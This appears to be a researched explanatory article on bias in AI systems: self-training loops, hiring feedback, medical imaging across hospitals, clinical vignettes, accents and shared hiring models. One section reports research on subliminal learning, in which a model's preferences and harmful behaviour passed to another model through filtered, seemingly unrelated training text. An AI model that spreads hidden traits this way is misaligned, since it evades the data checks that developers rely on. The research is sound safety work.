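Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models, sometimes deliberately and sometimes because such text is now widespread on the web. Repeating this process can erase rare cases. Suppose one in 100 biographies in a collection describes a male midwife, and a model that has learned this share exactly writes 100 new ones. There is a 37% chance that none of them describes a male midwife, in which case a model trained only on those 100 could not learn that male midwives exist. Shumailov and colleagues (2023) called the resulting decline "model collapse". Later research found that keeping enough human writing in the training data can prevent or weaken it.

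Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested whether social bias grows when a model is repeatedly trained on text it helped write. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on 27,752 human-written biographies, with equal numbers from 28 professions. In the seeded version, the model read the first 30 tokens of each biography and wrote the rest, producing about half of the text. The researchers trained it further on these biographies, had it write a new set, and repeated the cycle five times. In the few-shot version, the model saw three human-written examples and wrote whole biographies.

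To measure bias, the researchers showed the model biographies written by people and asked it to choose between the right profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. For each of 28 professions, they calculated the equal opportunity gap, which is the difference between how often the model chose correctly for men and for women. They then combined the gaps into an average that gives large gaps more weight. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. MMLU is a general knowledge test on which guessing scores 25%.

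| Round | Perplexity, seeded | MMLU, seeded | Gap, seeded | Gap, few-shot | Gap, human text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.07 | 42.1% | 13.18 | 13.18 | 13.18 |
| 1 | 13.60 | 42.0% | 15.84 | 16.36 | 12.57 |
| 2 | 12.83 | 39.5% | 15.37 | 18.82 | 11.31 |
| 3 | 12.07 | 35.5% | 15.90 | 15.64 | 12.44 |
| 4 | 11.47 | 33.8% | 20.37 | 13.93 | 12.57 |
| 5 | 10.55 | 32.1% | 19.38 | 13.45 | – |

When the researchers kept training on the original human biographies (last column), the gap stayed between 11 and 13, but the MMLU score fell to 34.6% by round 4, almost as far as in the seeded version. Repeated training therefore explains most of the loss of general knowledge, while the wider gap seems to come from training on the model's own text. The gap widened mostly where differences already existed. By round 5, for example, the model was 43 points better at recognising female nurses than male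 ones, up from 9.

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before a developer would notice anything wrong. Their seeded results support this only weakly. Perplexity improved, but the researchers measured it on each round's own training text, which may have become more predictable. MMLU scores fell by eight points over the four rounds in which the gap rose from 13.18 to 20.37, and a developer who ran that test would have noticed the drop. Better support comes from a variant in which they restarted from an earlier model each round instead of training the same one further. In that variant, with few-shot text, the gap rose to 19.66 by round 4, while accuracy at identifying professions rose from 80% to 83% and MMLU scores fell by less than three points.

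In the original few-shot version, the gap peaked in round 2 and ended close to where it began. By then the model scored no better than guessing on MMLU. The gap may have narrowed because the model had started to give the same answer about nearly everyone in some professions, which treats men and women alike but makes the answers useless.

The results are also noisy. Over the last three rounds, the gap for interior designers went from 33 points to 49 to 21, so small changes in the average may be due to chance. On CrowS-Pairs, the seeded model preferred a slightly smaller share of the gender stereotypes at the end than in round 0. The experiment also used only one model, with half a billion weights, trained on one kind of text. Large models learn from filtered mixtures that contain far more human writing, and nobody has shown that their bias grows in the same way.

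### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Automatically filtering out every biased passage in model-written text does not always prevent bias from spreading to a model trained on the rest. Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. When they fine-tuned another copy of the model on those numbers, the copy became 48 percentage points more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. They called this subliminal learning. Harmful behaviour also passed between models this way, even after they had filtered out numbers with bad associations.

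Number sequences are unusual training data. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, looked for the same effect in ordinary sentences. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved a certain animal, then asked it to paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects such as microscopes. A second model checked every paraphrase and discarded any that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed any that mentioned the animal or related words. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and, for comparison, another copy on paraphrases from a model with no favourite animal.

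| Animal | Increase in preference, unrelated sentences | Increase in preference, hostile sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 points | 18.1 points |
| Eagle | 11.1 points | 12.8 points |
| Owl | 3.6 points (not significant) | not tested |
| Elephant | 2.6 points | not tested |
| Wolf | 2.1 points | not tested |

The last column comes from a second experiment, in which the model that preferred dolphins paraphrased insults about them. The copy trained on these paraphrases still came to prefer dolphins. The preference must therefore have passed through the choice of words, unless the researchers' checks missed small differences in meaning. How word choice carries a preference in ordinary sentences is unknown. For number sequences, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) traced most of the effect to the few tokens at which a model with a different preference would have written something else.

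The effect was strong for only two of the five animals, and an animal preference is far simpler than a prejudice about job applicants. The model that wrote the text and the model that learned from it were also copies of each other. Evidence on transfer between different models is mixed. In one study that found such transfer, the text still contained traces of the trait that a filter might catch. The main risk is therefore to developers who use a model to write training data for itself or closely related models. Gisler and colleagues suggest that developers record which model wrote each text and test that model for bias, since inspecting the text may not be enough.

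### Decisions that shape the next dataset

Even a model that generates no text can distort later data by affecting which outcomes are recorded. In the hiring example, the firm could calculate true positive rates of 84% and 70% only because it had given all 200 applicants a trial. Suppose it now hires only the people the model shortlists. Everyone who does well in its new records was shortlisted, so the measured true positive rate is 100% in both groups and the equal opportunity gap no longer appears in the data. Capable people whom the model passes over, like the 12 from group B, would have no recorded outcomes to learn from. If many employers use the same model, a situation that *Monocultural Biases* (2026) examines, other firms' records may not include them either.

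A firm that overrates a group, such as the graduates of a college, tends to correct its mistake because it hires some of them, sees them struggle and lowers its estimate. If it underrates the group, it hires none of them and never finds out. A firm that retrains its model on its own records can therefore keep an unfair belief for years without any new evidence for it.

Such a belief does not have to come from the original training data. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2021) showed in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration* that people can form false stereotypes through their choices of whom to try. Researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago gave language models a hiring game that involves such choices (Wu, Liu and colleagues, *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, 2025, revised 2026). The player recruits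 for an imaginary city with four invented ethnic groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, a job such as doctor or cleaner opens up, each group puts forward one candidate, and the player picks one. Yildirim (2026) explains in *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* that the player then learns whether that choice succeeded. The player never learns how the other three candidates would have done.

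Every candidate had a 90% chance of success in every job, but the models quickly sorted the groups into different occupations. In one example, a model hired an Aima as a teacher, and the hire failed. It then hired an Aima to collect rubbish, on the guess that Aimas might suit manual work. When that hire succeeded, the model treated manual work as what Aimas were good at. Bad luck of this kind is common. If a player tries each of the four groups once in a job, there is a 34% chance that at least one hire fails.

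The researchers calculated an index of how strongly each player separated the groups by occupation. It averaged 1.39 for the models and 0.84 for people, according to the Chinese writer 快刀青衣 in *AI招聘最隐蔽的偏见* (2026). InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *На основі власного досвіду. ШІ може самостійно формувати нові упередження* (2026) adds that the study covered 15 models from six developers, that OpenAI's o3 separated the groups most, and that newer reasoning models were more prone to separating them. The researchers think the models scored higher because they stick to whatever has worked, while people try new options more often. A more capable model is better at finding patterns in past results, including patterns that arose by chance.

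Clean training data would not have prevented this, because the groups were invented and the stereotypes differed from run to run. Early luck must have determined which group got which job. A developer auditing the models before the game would have found no bias about the Aimas. The employer would not have noticed a problem afterwards, because any way of choosing gives a success rate of about 90%.

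A real application contains much better evidence about a person than the name of an invented group, so luck should matter less. The game also gave players no reward for trying a variety of people. But real employers seldom get such a reward either, and they could use an applicant's school or neighbourhood the way players used the group's name.

Telling the models to be fair, or to show their reasoning, did not solve the problem. 快刀青衣 recommends leaving final decisions to people, which might help, although people formed stereotypes in the same game. An employer could address the problem more directly by reserving some places for applicants the model would reject. In the hiring example, 20% of the people passed over in each group would have done well, compared with 70% of those shortlisted. If the firm filled five of every 100 places from the people passed over, it would hire two or three fewer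 good employees on average, but it would start to record how such applicants perform, which its current data lacks.

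## How leftover bias makes a system unreliable

Residual bias can make a system's stated accuracy wrong for many of the people who rely on it. Suppose a vendor's diagnostic software is right about 95% of patients in a group that makes up nine-tenths of its users, and about 75% of patients in the group that makes up the rest. Its overall accuracy is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 75% = 93%

The vendor can truthfully advertise 93% accuracy, although neither group gets it. The software is right 95% of the time for the larger group and 75% of the time for the smaller group, which means it is wrong five times as often for the smaller group. In a clinic where six in ten patients come from the smaller group, its accuracy would be 83%.

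A buyer cannot work out each group's accuracy from the average alone. If overall accuracy is 93% and the smaller group makes up a tenth of users, accuracy for that group could be anywhere from 30% to 100%. An update can even raise the average while making the software worse for the smaller group. If accuracy rises to 97% in the larger group and falls to 65% in the smaller one, the overall figure rises to 93.8%.

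A UK pilot study, *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers* (2026), found a similar conflict in software that screens speech for signs of cognitive decline. Classifiers that used linguistic features were more accurate but also more biased in favour of people who speak only English, particularly in memory, fluency and reading tasks. The software wrongly flagged healthy multilingual speakers more often. A clinic that bought the most accurate classifier could therefore have ended up with one of the more biased ones.

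The bias showed up only in the final classifications. The speech recogniser made about as many transcription errors for multilingual speakers as for monolingual ones, so checking it on its own would not have revealed the problem. However, a pilot study can easily miss a small difference in error rates.

### Shortcuts that stop working

A model's stated accuracy can become wrong for everybody when conditions change. *Drop the shortcuts* (Wang, Kuo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of a chest X-ray, which a model may rely on instead of the signs of pneumonia. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 X-rays from each of two hospitals that use different markers, and 900 of the patients at one hospital have pneumonia but only 100 at the other do. A model that uses only the marker is right 90% of the time on these data, even though it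 has learned nothing about lungs.

The marker is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label describes. If the hospitals later divide patients more evenly, so that 60% of patients at one hospital and 40% at the other have pneumonia, the model's accuracy drops to 60%.

Suppose a second model relies on the lungs and is right 85% of the time under both arrangements. The model that reads the marker would still score higher, 90% to 85%, on X-rays held back from the training data, because they contain the same coincidence. To see that the second model is more reliable, the developer would need to test both on X-rays from another time or place.

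A model can also use a patient's age, sex or race as a shortcut if a disease was more common in one group in the training data.

### Fairness at one hospital and at the next

Models can infer a patient's race, sex and age from medical images far better than radiologists can. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) investigated whether this information makes diagnoses unfair, and what happens when developers remove it. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, each for one of four tasks: detecting an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs or a collapsed lung, or deciding that an X-ray shows nothing wrong. They then compared how often the models missed a disease or called an ill patient healthy in different groups, since these errors are the most likely to delay treatment.

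To test how much a trained model had learned about patients' groups, the researchers froze its internal features and trained a simple classifier to predict each patient's group from them. The features contained a great deal of information about age, race and sex, and models whose features contained more of it also tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups. When the task was to identify patients with nothing wrong, the correlation was 0.82 for age, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. When the task was to detect collapsed lungs, the correlation was 0.59 for sex. Some gaps between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over reached 30 percentage points.

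These correlations do not prove that the models used group membership to diagnose people. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, a model can encode a patient's age without using it. Age also changes how a chest looks, so some cases may be harder to read.

On patients from the training site, models trained in the ordinary way to detect an enlarged heart had miss rates that differed by 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest patients. Two known remedies could close this gap with little loss in how well the models separated ill patients from healthy ones. GroupDRO concentrates training on the worst-served group, and DANN trains a model to remove information that a second network uses to predict a patient's group.

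The smaller a model's gap in error rates between groups, the more its calibration differed between them, with a correlation of −0.85 for age. A doctor who reads such a model's output as a probability would be misled more about one group than another. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that some conflict between equal error rates and equal calibration is unavoidable when groups have different rates of disease. For some tasks, the models with smaller gaps also scored lower on average precision and on F1, a measure that combines precision with the true positive rate.

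Yang and colleagues then tested the models on five other collections of X-rays, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Models that performed well overall in Boston generally did so elsewhere, but their fairness was much less predictable. The table counts the 16 combinations of task and attribute by how closely a model's fairness in Boston matched its fairness elsewhere.

| Correlation between fairness in Boston and elsewhere | Combinations |
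|---|---|
| 0.5 or higher | 8 |
| Positive but below 0.5 | 3 |
| Negative | 5 |

A negative correlation means that models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Race was hard to test because only one of the outside collections recorded it.

The researchers also worked out why a gap changes when a model moves:

new gap = old gap + (change in one group's error rate − change in the other's)

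One model trained on X-rays from Stanford, in California, wrongly called ill women and ill men healthy at rates that differed by 0.1 percentage points on Stanford's own X-rays, so it would have passed a fairness audit there. When the same model was used on the Boston X-rays, this error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, which widened the gap to 3.2 points.

### Choosing a model for a hospital nobody has tested

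A developer who has data from only one hospital still has to decide which model to release. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing among models whose overall performance was close to the best. They checked each choice in 42 tests on outside data, covering different datasets, tasks and attributes. Choosing the model whose features revealed least about patients' groups led to smaller gaps between groups, on average, than the more obvious rule of choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. Among the training methods, DANN did best.

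A likely reason is that a model can look fair at one hospital because its errors happen to balance there. When that balance changes, a model with little information about age or race is probably less likely to make errors based on them. This is only an average advantage. The paper reports a p-value below 10⁻⁹⁰ for the advantage, but this seems to come from resampling the same 42 tests 1,000 times, so it does not show how well the rule would work at another hospital. The researchers also warn against hiding attributes that are real causes of disease, such as sex in breast cancer.

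Adding synthetic images to the training data can help too. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, trained a model to generate medical images and added them to the real ones. On chest X-rays from an outside collection, this cut the performance gap between men and women by 44.6% and improved average performance by 5.2%. In another test, the researchers limited the training data to 100 skin photographs of the underrepresented sex. Synthetic images then improved the detection of high-risk conditions in Australian patients by 63.5%. However, the image generator had already trained on unlabelled photographs from Australia, so the Australian data was not entirely new to the system.

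Wang and colleagues used a method that does not require knowing patients' race, age or sex. They rotated, stretched and warped the training images, which made this information harder to infer. In chest X-rays, disparities in error rates fell by 5% between racial groups, 14% between age groups and 22% between the sexes. All of these remedies left part of the gap.

### Irrelevant details that change the answer

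A model can be equally accurate for two groups and still treat the same person differently depending on which group they belong to. Suppose a model judges 100 patients' cases twice, once with every patient described as White and once with every patient described as Black, and is right about 90 of them each time. It may have made the same ten mistakes both times, or six right answers may have become wrong and six wrong answers right, which would mean that changing the patient's race changed the answer for 12 patients. Researchers have to compare the two sets of answers case by case to find out which happened.

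Medical researchers run such comparisons with vignettes, short descriptions of patients. In one of the largest experiments, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases. They presented each case with 32 different patient backgrounds and collected over 1.7 million outputs, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, an announcement from Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution. AIM Research's *Not All Patients Are Equal in the Eyes of AI* reports that half of the cases were real and half synthetic.

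The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients with high incomes, and were more likely to recommend no further tests for those with low incomes. TechTarget reports that they recommended mental health assessments for some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times as often as was "clinically indicated".

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026) gives the same figure as a comparison with other groups, which is a different claim. If doctors thought 5% of patients needed an assessment and a model recommended one for 30% of every group, the model would recommend six times as many assessments as the doctors but treat every group alike.

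Newer models do not necessarily do better. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 emergency cases, each with the 32 backgrounds and once with none. GPT-5's decisions varied with the patient's background at least as much as the older GPT-4o's, and on several measures it seemed worse.

The effect can be much smaller in other fields. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 100 invented cases of stomach and bowel problems, each in 34 versions. The clearest differences were again in mental health referrals. The odds of a referral were 1.49 times as high for low-income patients as for patients with no stated background, and 1.63 times as high for Black patients without housing. If a model refers 20% of patients with no stated background,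 an odds ratio of 1.49 means it refers about 27% of low-income patients.

### Clear cases and ambiguous ones

The 2026 study of eating disorders by McCalla and colleagues shows how much the results depend on the choice of cases. Half of its vignettes described anorexia explicitly, such as a patient who had lost over 15% of their body weight. The other half described vaguer symptoms and included signs that could point to another illness. The models diagnosed anorexia in almost 100% of the explicit cases, whatever the patient's background. In the ambiguous cases, they diagnosed it only 23.6% of the time on average, and the patient's background made a large difference.

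A hospital that tested these models on textbook cases would find them accurate and fair, but real patients are often more like the ambiguous cases.

In the study, the odds of a depression diagnosis were six times as high for Black patients as for White patients with identical symptoms. The paper's abstract describes Black patients as "over 6 times more likely" to get the diagnosis, but that confuses odds with probability. If a model diagnosed depression in 20% of White patients (odds of 1 to 4), six times the odds would mean diagnosing it in about 60% of Black patients, which is three times the rate and still a huge difference. For Latine patients the odds ratio was even higher, at 9.57.

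The models' odds of diagnosing anorexia in women were only 0.43 times those for men, even though anorexia is more common in women and clinicians have tended to overlook it in men. So the models were not simply copying doctors' biases, and base rates cannot explain the gap either. A hospital that tested only for the usual human prejudices would have checked whether the models overlooked anorexia in men, when their bias was against diagnosing it in women.

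### From vignettes to real care

Vignettes are good evidence of cause and effect. McCalla and colleagues changed only the description of the patient, so that description must have caused any consistent difference in diagnosis. This would be hard to establish with hospital records, because real patients from different groups also differ in their symptoms, their treatment and what doctors wrote about them.

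The experiments do not show why a model reacts to a description, and they do not always show which of its answers is wrong, because an ambiguous vignette may have no single correct diagnosis. Some details may be relevant to care even if they do not change the symptoms. A patient with no home may need a different discharge plan, and a doctor might reasonably ask about their mental health. A different answer is therefore the strongest evidence of bias when the detail could not plausibly affect the decision, as with race and the need for a scan.

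Vignettes also do not show how often patients come to harm. Real records seldom open with a sentence listing a patient's race, income and fluency in English, so the experiments may make these details more prominent than they are in practice. But real notes contain many indirect cues that vignettes leave out. Language models helped write the cases in both the gastroenterology and eating disorder studies, and Levartovsky and colleagues did not test whether different prompts would change the results. Doctors may reject a model's bad advice, although they corrected little of the error in the health-care algorithm that predicted costs.

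### Accents

Outside medicine, a speaker's accent can affect a system's output just as a patient's background can. Some companies use AI to transcribe job interviews and score candidates on clarity, keywords or sentiment. Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) reports that the leading transcription systems get Black speakers' words wrong much more often than white speakers'. A good answer can therefore get a low score because the software transcribed it incorrectly.

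Newer models take in speech directly, so a speaker's accent can affect their answers even when they recognize every word correctly. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compared such models' answers to speakers with six English accents, using a language model as the judge. When the judge picked the best and worst answers from small groups, no accent differed significantly from mainstream US English. But when it compared two answers at a time, those given to speakers with Eastern European accents won only 31.6% of the time and lost to those for every other accent.

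The gap also depended on the model. LFM2-Audio's helpfulness score was 0.59 points higher for Southern British accents, which it served best, than for Eastern European accents, which it served worst. Qwen3-Omni's best and worst scores differed by only 0.14 points. Speakers would have had trouble noticing these differences because the answers were equally polite, with 88% of respectfulness comparisons ending in a tie.

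Bias also varies with the task. *VIBE* (2026) measured how much audio models' answers changed with the speaker's accent. In a test with recordings of 24 speakers, the average bias score was 8.25 when the models gave advice and 1.97, the lowest of the five tasks, when they reviewed job candidates. A company that audited only the reviews would have learned little about bias in the advice. Comparisons between models were more stable, since models with more accent bias on one collection of recordings also tended to have more on another (rank correlation 0.76).

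### For whom, where and when a figure holds

An accuracy figure describes how a model performs on a particular group of people at one place and time. Even if the model makes each type of error at the same rate everywhere, the meaning of its results can change with how common a condition is. In the X-ray collections that Yang and colleagues used, 8.7% of the images from Stanford showed a collapsed lung, compared with 0.3% of those from Alicante in Spain. If a model detected 80% of collapsed lungs and wrongly flagged 10% of the other X-rays, about 43% of the images it flagged in the Stanford collection would show a collapsed lung, compared with about 2% in the Alicante collection.

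| Measure | Stanford | Alicante |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays that show a collapsed lung | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Accuracy | 89% | 90% |
| Precision | 43% | 2% |

Accuracy is slightly higher in Alicante, but 98% of the alarms there would be false, so doctors would soon learn to ignore the model.

A hospital has to test a system on its own patients to know what it will do for them. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou cites a widely used algorithm for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that performed poorly at its standard alert thresholds. A hospital can check for such problems by running the software on recent cases without showing doctors the results. Yet Ktena and colleagues cite a finding that only 24% of published studies test their algorithms on outside patients or compare their results with experts'. Yang and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates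 medical devices, does not require such outside tests of clinical AI.

A small local test can find a serious failure. If software is right about 75% of a group, a random sample of 100 patients from that group will usually give a figure within about nine points of the truth. That is enough to show that the advertised 93% does not apply to them, though detecting small gaps or testing small groups takes far more data. The hospital also needs trustworthy answers to test against. Checking the health-care algorithm against the hospital's own cost records would have hidden the bias, because those records share it.

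Vendors and public benchmarks can reveal some of these problems earlier by publishing results for each group. In November 2026 the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking of speech-recognition systems, added Nigerian and Egyptian English to the accents it covers (Bezzam, 2026, *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard*). A company with many Nigerian customers can now compare systems on speech closer to that of its customers, but it still has to test them with its own microphones, background noise and vocabulary.

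A model that tests well once can become unreliable later, because patients, equipment and software versions change. Yang and colleagues recommend continuously monitoring a model's performance, both overall and for each group, along with patients' outcomes. But if no doctor looks at the X-rays that the model labels normal, the hospital may never learn which of those patients were ill. It can ask radiologists to read a random sample of these X-rays. If 3% of those in one group show a missed disease, a sample of 100 from that group has a 95% chance of including at least one missed case.

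## One biased model behind many hiring decisions

If one employer misjudges a capable applicant, she can apply to another. This helps her less if both use the same software, because the second is likely to repeat the first one's mistake.

### Independent errors and shared errors

Suppose she applies to ten employers, each of which wrongly rejects 42% of capable applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.42¹⁰, or about one in 5,850. If all ten use an identical model and give it the same information, she gets the same answer every time.

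| Employers' method | Average number of acceptances | Chance that all ten reject her |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent judgements | 5.8 | 0.017% |
| One identical model | 5.8 | 42% |

Each employer rejects 42% of capable applicants whether the errors are independent or come from one shared model, so no single employer would notice the difference. With independent errors, almost every capable applicant passes at least one employer's screening. With a shared model, the same 42% are rejected by every employer, while the other 58% pass every screening.

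If the models are similar but not identical, the result falls in between. Suppose the ten models tend to reject some of the same applicants, so that half of all capable applicants have a 64% chance of rejection from each model and the other half have a 20% chance. The average rejection rate is still 42%, but the chance that all ten reject a capable applicant is now about one in 170.

Bias against a group works the same way. If some employers underrate group B and others overrate it, its members lose chances at some firms and gain them at others. The stereotypes that models formed in the game with invented groups varied from run to run, so they might partly cancel across employers. A bias that every employer gets from the same model does not cancel, because it pushes all their decisions in the same direction.

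### How one vendor built its models

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied shared models in real use. The vendor pymetrics, which screens job applicants with online games, gave the researchers records of 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The company's models had scored every application. Under the agreement, pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

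Applicants played 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as altruism, processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 of the client's employees in that job from those of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 meant "do not recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications got that result. Each position attracted about 2,400 applications, so recruiters were unlikely to look at those the model had not recommended.

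The label therefore recorded who had the job rather than how well they did it. If an employer had favoured one group in the past, the model could learn to score people higher for playing the games as that group does, since game results can act as proxies for race even though they do not record it. pymetrics tried to prevent this by debiasing each model. In a study it funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that the training process constrained them to avoid adverse impact.

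### The four-fifths rule

A hiring method has an adverse impact if it selects one group at a substantially lower rate than another, whether or not anyone intended it to. Bommasani and colleagues used the two-part test of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces US employment discrimination law.

The first part is the four-fifths rule from the hiring example, under which a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 counts as a substantial difference. The second part checks that the difference is too large to put down to chance. It calculates

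z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[s × (1 − s) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where s₁ and s₂ are the higher and lower selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in the two groups, and s is the selection rate for both groups together. The difference is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96.

The model in the hiring example selects 60% of applicants in group A and 40% in group B, so it fails the first part. With 100 applicants in each group, z is 2.83, so it also fails the second part and has an adverse impact on group B. With only 20 applicants in each group, the same rates would give a z of 1.26, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

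Adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation, but it does not make a hiring method illegal. An employer may be able to show that the method serves a business need, and the outcome of the dispute can then depend on whether a less discriminatory method would meet that need equally well.

### What pooling hid

Researchers at pymetrics had earlier combined the results for all positions and found no difference large enough to prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled their data. The models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, in line with US guidelines, and left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race.

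| Group | Overall selection rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 | 14.7% |
| Hispanic/Latino | 56.8% | 748 | 6 | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 | 0.8% |

The models had an adverse impact on Black applicants at 10.62% of positions. Those positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, or 25.87% of all applications Black applicants submitted. If the models had recommended Black applicants there as often as the most selected group, they would have recommended another 11,513 of these applications. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants was 29,320 out of 115,317 applications.

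Testing hundreds of positions will produce some false alarms. Before correction, 136 positions failed the test for Black applicants. The researchers then applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, a stricter threshold that limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged positions to 5%. This left 82 positions, of which about four could be expected to be false alarms. The same procedure flagged only four positions for White applicants, further evidence that chance explains little of the result.

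Stanford HAI's summary of the research, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, explains the effect of pooling with an imaginary tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so that the two patterns cancel out. Cancelling probably explains little here, since so few positions had an adverse impact on White applicants. More likely, many positions with small gaps diluted a few with large ones. Suppose ten positions each attract equal numbers of Black and White applicants. The models recommend 60% of White applicants for every position. They recommend 57% of Black applicants for each of nine positions and 30% for the tenth. The pooled ratio is 0.91, although the ratio at the tenth position is 0.5.

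An official audit could miss the same problem. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and its guidance lets a vendor give the auditor data from several employers. The government's worked example appears to merge all of that data. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors test each position separately.

About 60% of applicants had no recorded race. The researchers expect they underestimated the total adverse impact, partly because the missing data left some positions with too few people to test. The true share of positions could be higher or lower than 10.62% if people who reported their race played the games differently from those who did not.

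The study also had no data on job performance, so it does not show whether the scores predict who will do well. Nor does it show that the models were more biased than the recruiters they replaced, although Stanford HAI's summary describes such tools as increasing racial bias. The researchers could not see how pymetrics developed the models, so they don't know why debiasing failed for some positions. The company may have checked its models on people who differed from those who later applied.

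### Rejection by every employer

Bommasani and colleagues also counted how often the models rejected the same person for every position they applied to. This happened to 4% of the people who made exactly ten applications, but there were only 522 of them, so that is about 21 people. The figure for four applications is more reliable because 35,712 people made that many. The models rejected 10% of them every time, compared with the 3% expected if each application had an independent 42% chance of rejection.

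That comparison is rough, because some positions reject far more than 42% of applicants. The researchers therefore used each position's own rejection rate to calculate the share of people who would be rejected everywhere they applied if the decisions were independent. The actual share was higher for every number of applications.

Identical models caused only a little of this. Different employers shared 42 of the models, but few people applied to two employers that used the same one. Usually, different models scored the same information, because pymetrics stored each applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days. Someone who played badly because she was ill could carry those results to other employers for most of a year.

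Even employers that share no software would often reject the same weak applicants. For a baseline, Bommasani and colleagues used a study in which Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that data, rejections by different companies coincided about as often as they would by chance. However, Kline and his colleagues had designed the applications to be equally appealing, which removed much of the variation in quality that leads employers to agree. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates the effect of sharing a vendor. A better test would have several vendors judge the same real applicants.

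People rejected everywhere they applied might still succeed if they applied more widely. To test this, the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, whether or not they had applied for those jobs. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models. Because nobody applies for every kind of job, the researchers then limited each person to models connected to their real choices through other people's applications. It then took 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below one in 1,000, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

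### Ten language models, before and after post-training

Employers that choose different vendors may get similar decisions if the vendors' products run on language models with similar training. *Monocultural Biases* tested this with ten open models from ten developers, using the pre-trained and post-trained versions of each. Each prompt contained a job vacancy and two invented candidates, and the model chose which one to invite to interview. The researchers changed one candidate's name to suggest a different race or sex, and the graduation year to suggest an age under 35 or over 45. They covered 76 occupations and ran each version of a prompt 20 times, switching the order of the candidates halfway through.

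A candidate counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more than half the time.

| Measure | Pre-trained models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in callbacks explained by qualifications | 9.3% | 16.5% |
| Variation explained by race, sex and age | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Candidates excluded | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Lowest and highest exclusion rate among demographic groups | 2.9% and 8.3% | 12.2% and 21.7% |

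Post-training made the models better at choosing the candidate whose qualifications matched the job. The researchers measured this match by comparing the candidate's job titles, degree and skills with those in the vacancy, which does not show who would have done the job better. Even after post-training, qualifications explained only about a sixth of the variation in callbacks.

Post-training also lowered callback rates for older candidates relative to younger ones, by an average of 3.6 percentage points. Eight of the ten models shifted this way. IBM's Granite 4 went from treating the two age groups equally to calling back older candidates 10 percentage points less often. The average changes for race and sex were smaller and came mostly from one or two models. Unlike pymetrics' models, the ten models tended to favour Black candidates, so a finding about one kind of hiring software may not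 apply to another.

Much of the rise in exclusion from 5.6% to 17.3% may be harmless. All ten models chose between the same two candidates, so one had to lose each time. Models that chose by tossing a coin would exclude about 1% of candidates, while models that agreed perfectly on the better candidate would exclude half. A higher exclusion rate therefore partly reflects greater consistency among the models. Real applicants also face different rivals at each employer, so someone who lost to one strong rival ten times in this test could still get a job.

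The difference between age groups is harder to excuse. The same candidates appeared in both groups with different graduation years, yet the post-trained models excluded 20.1% of the older versions and 14.5% of the younger ones. So for every 100 older candidates, five or six more were rejected almost everywhere because of their apparent age, with no benefit to employers.

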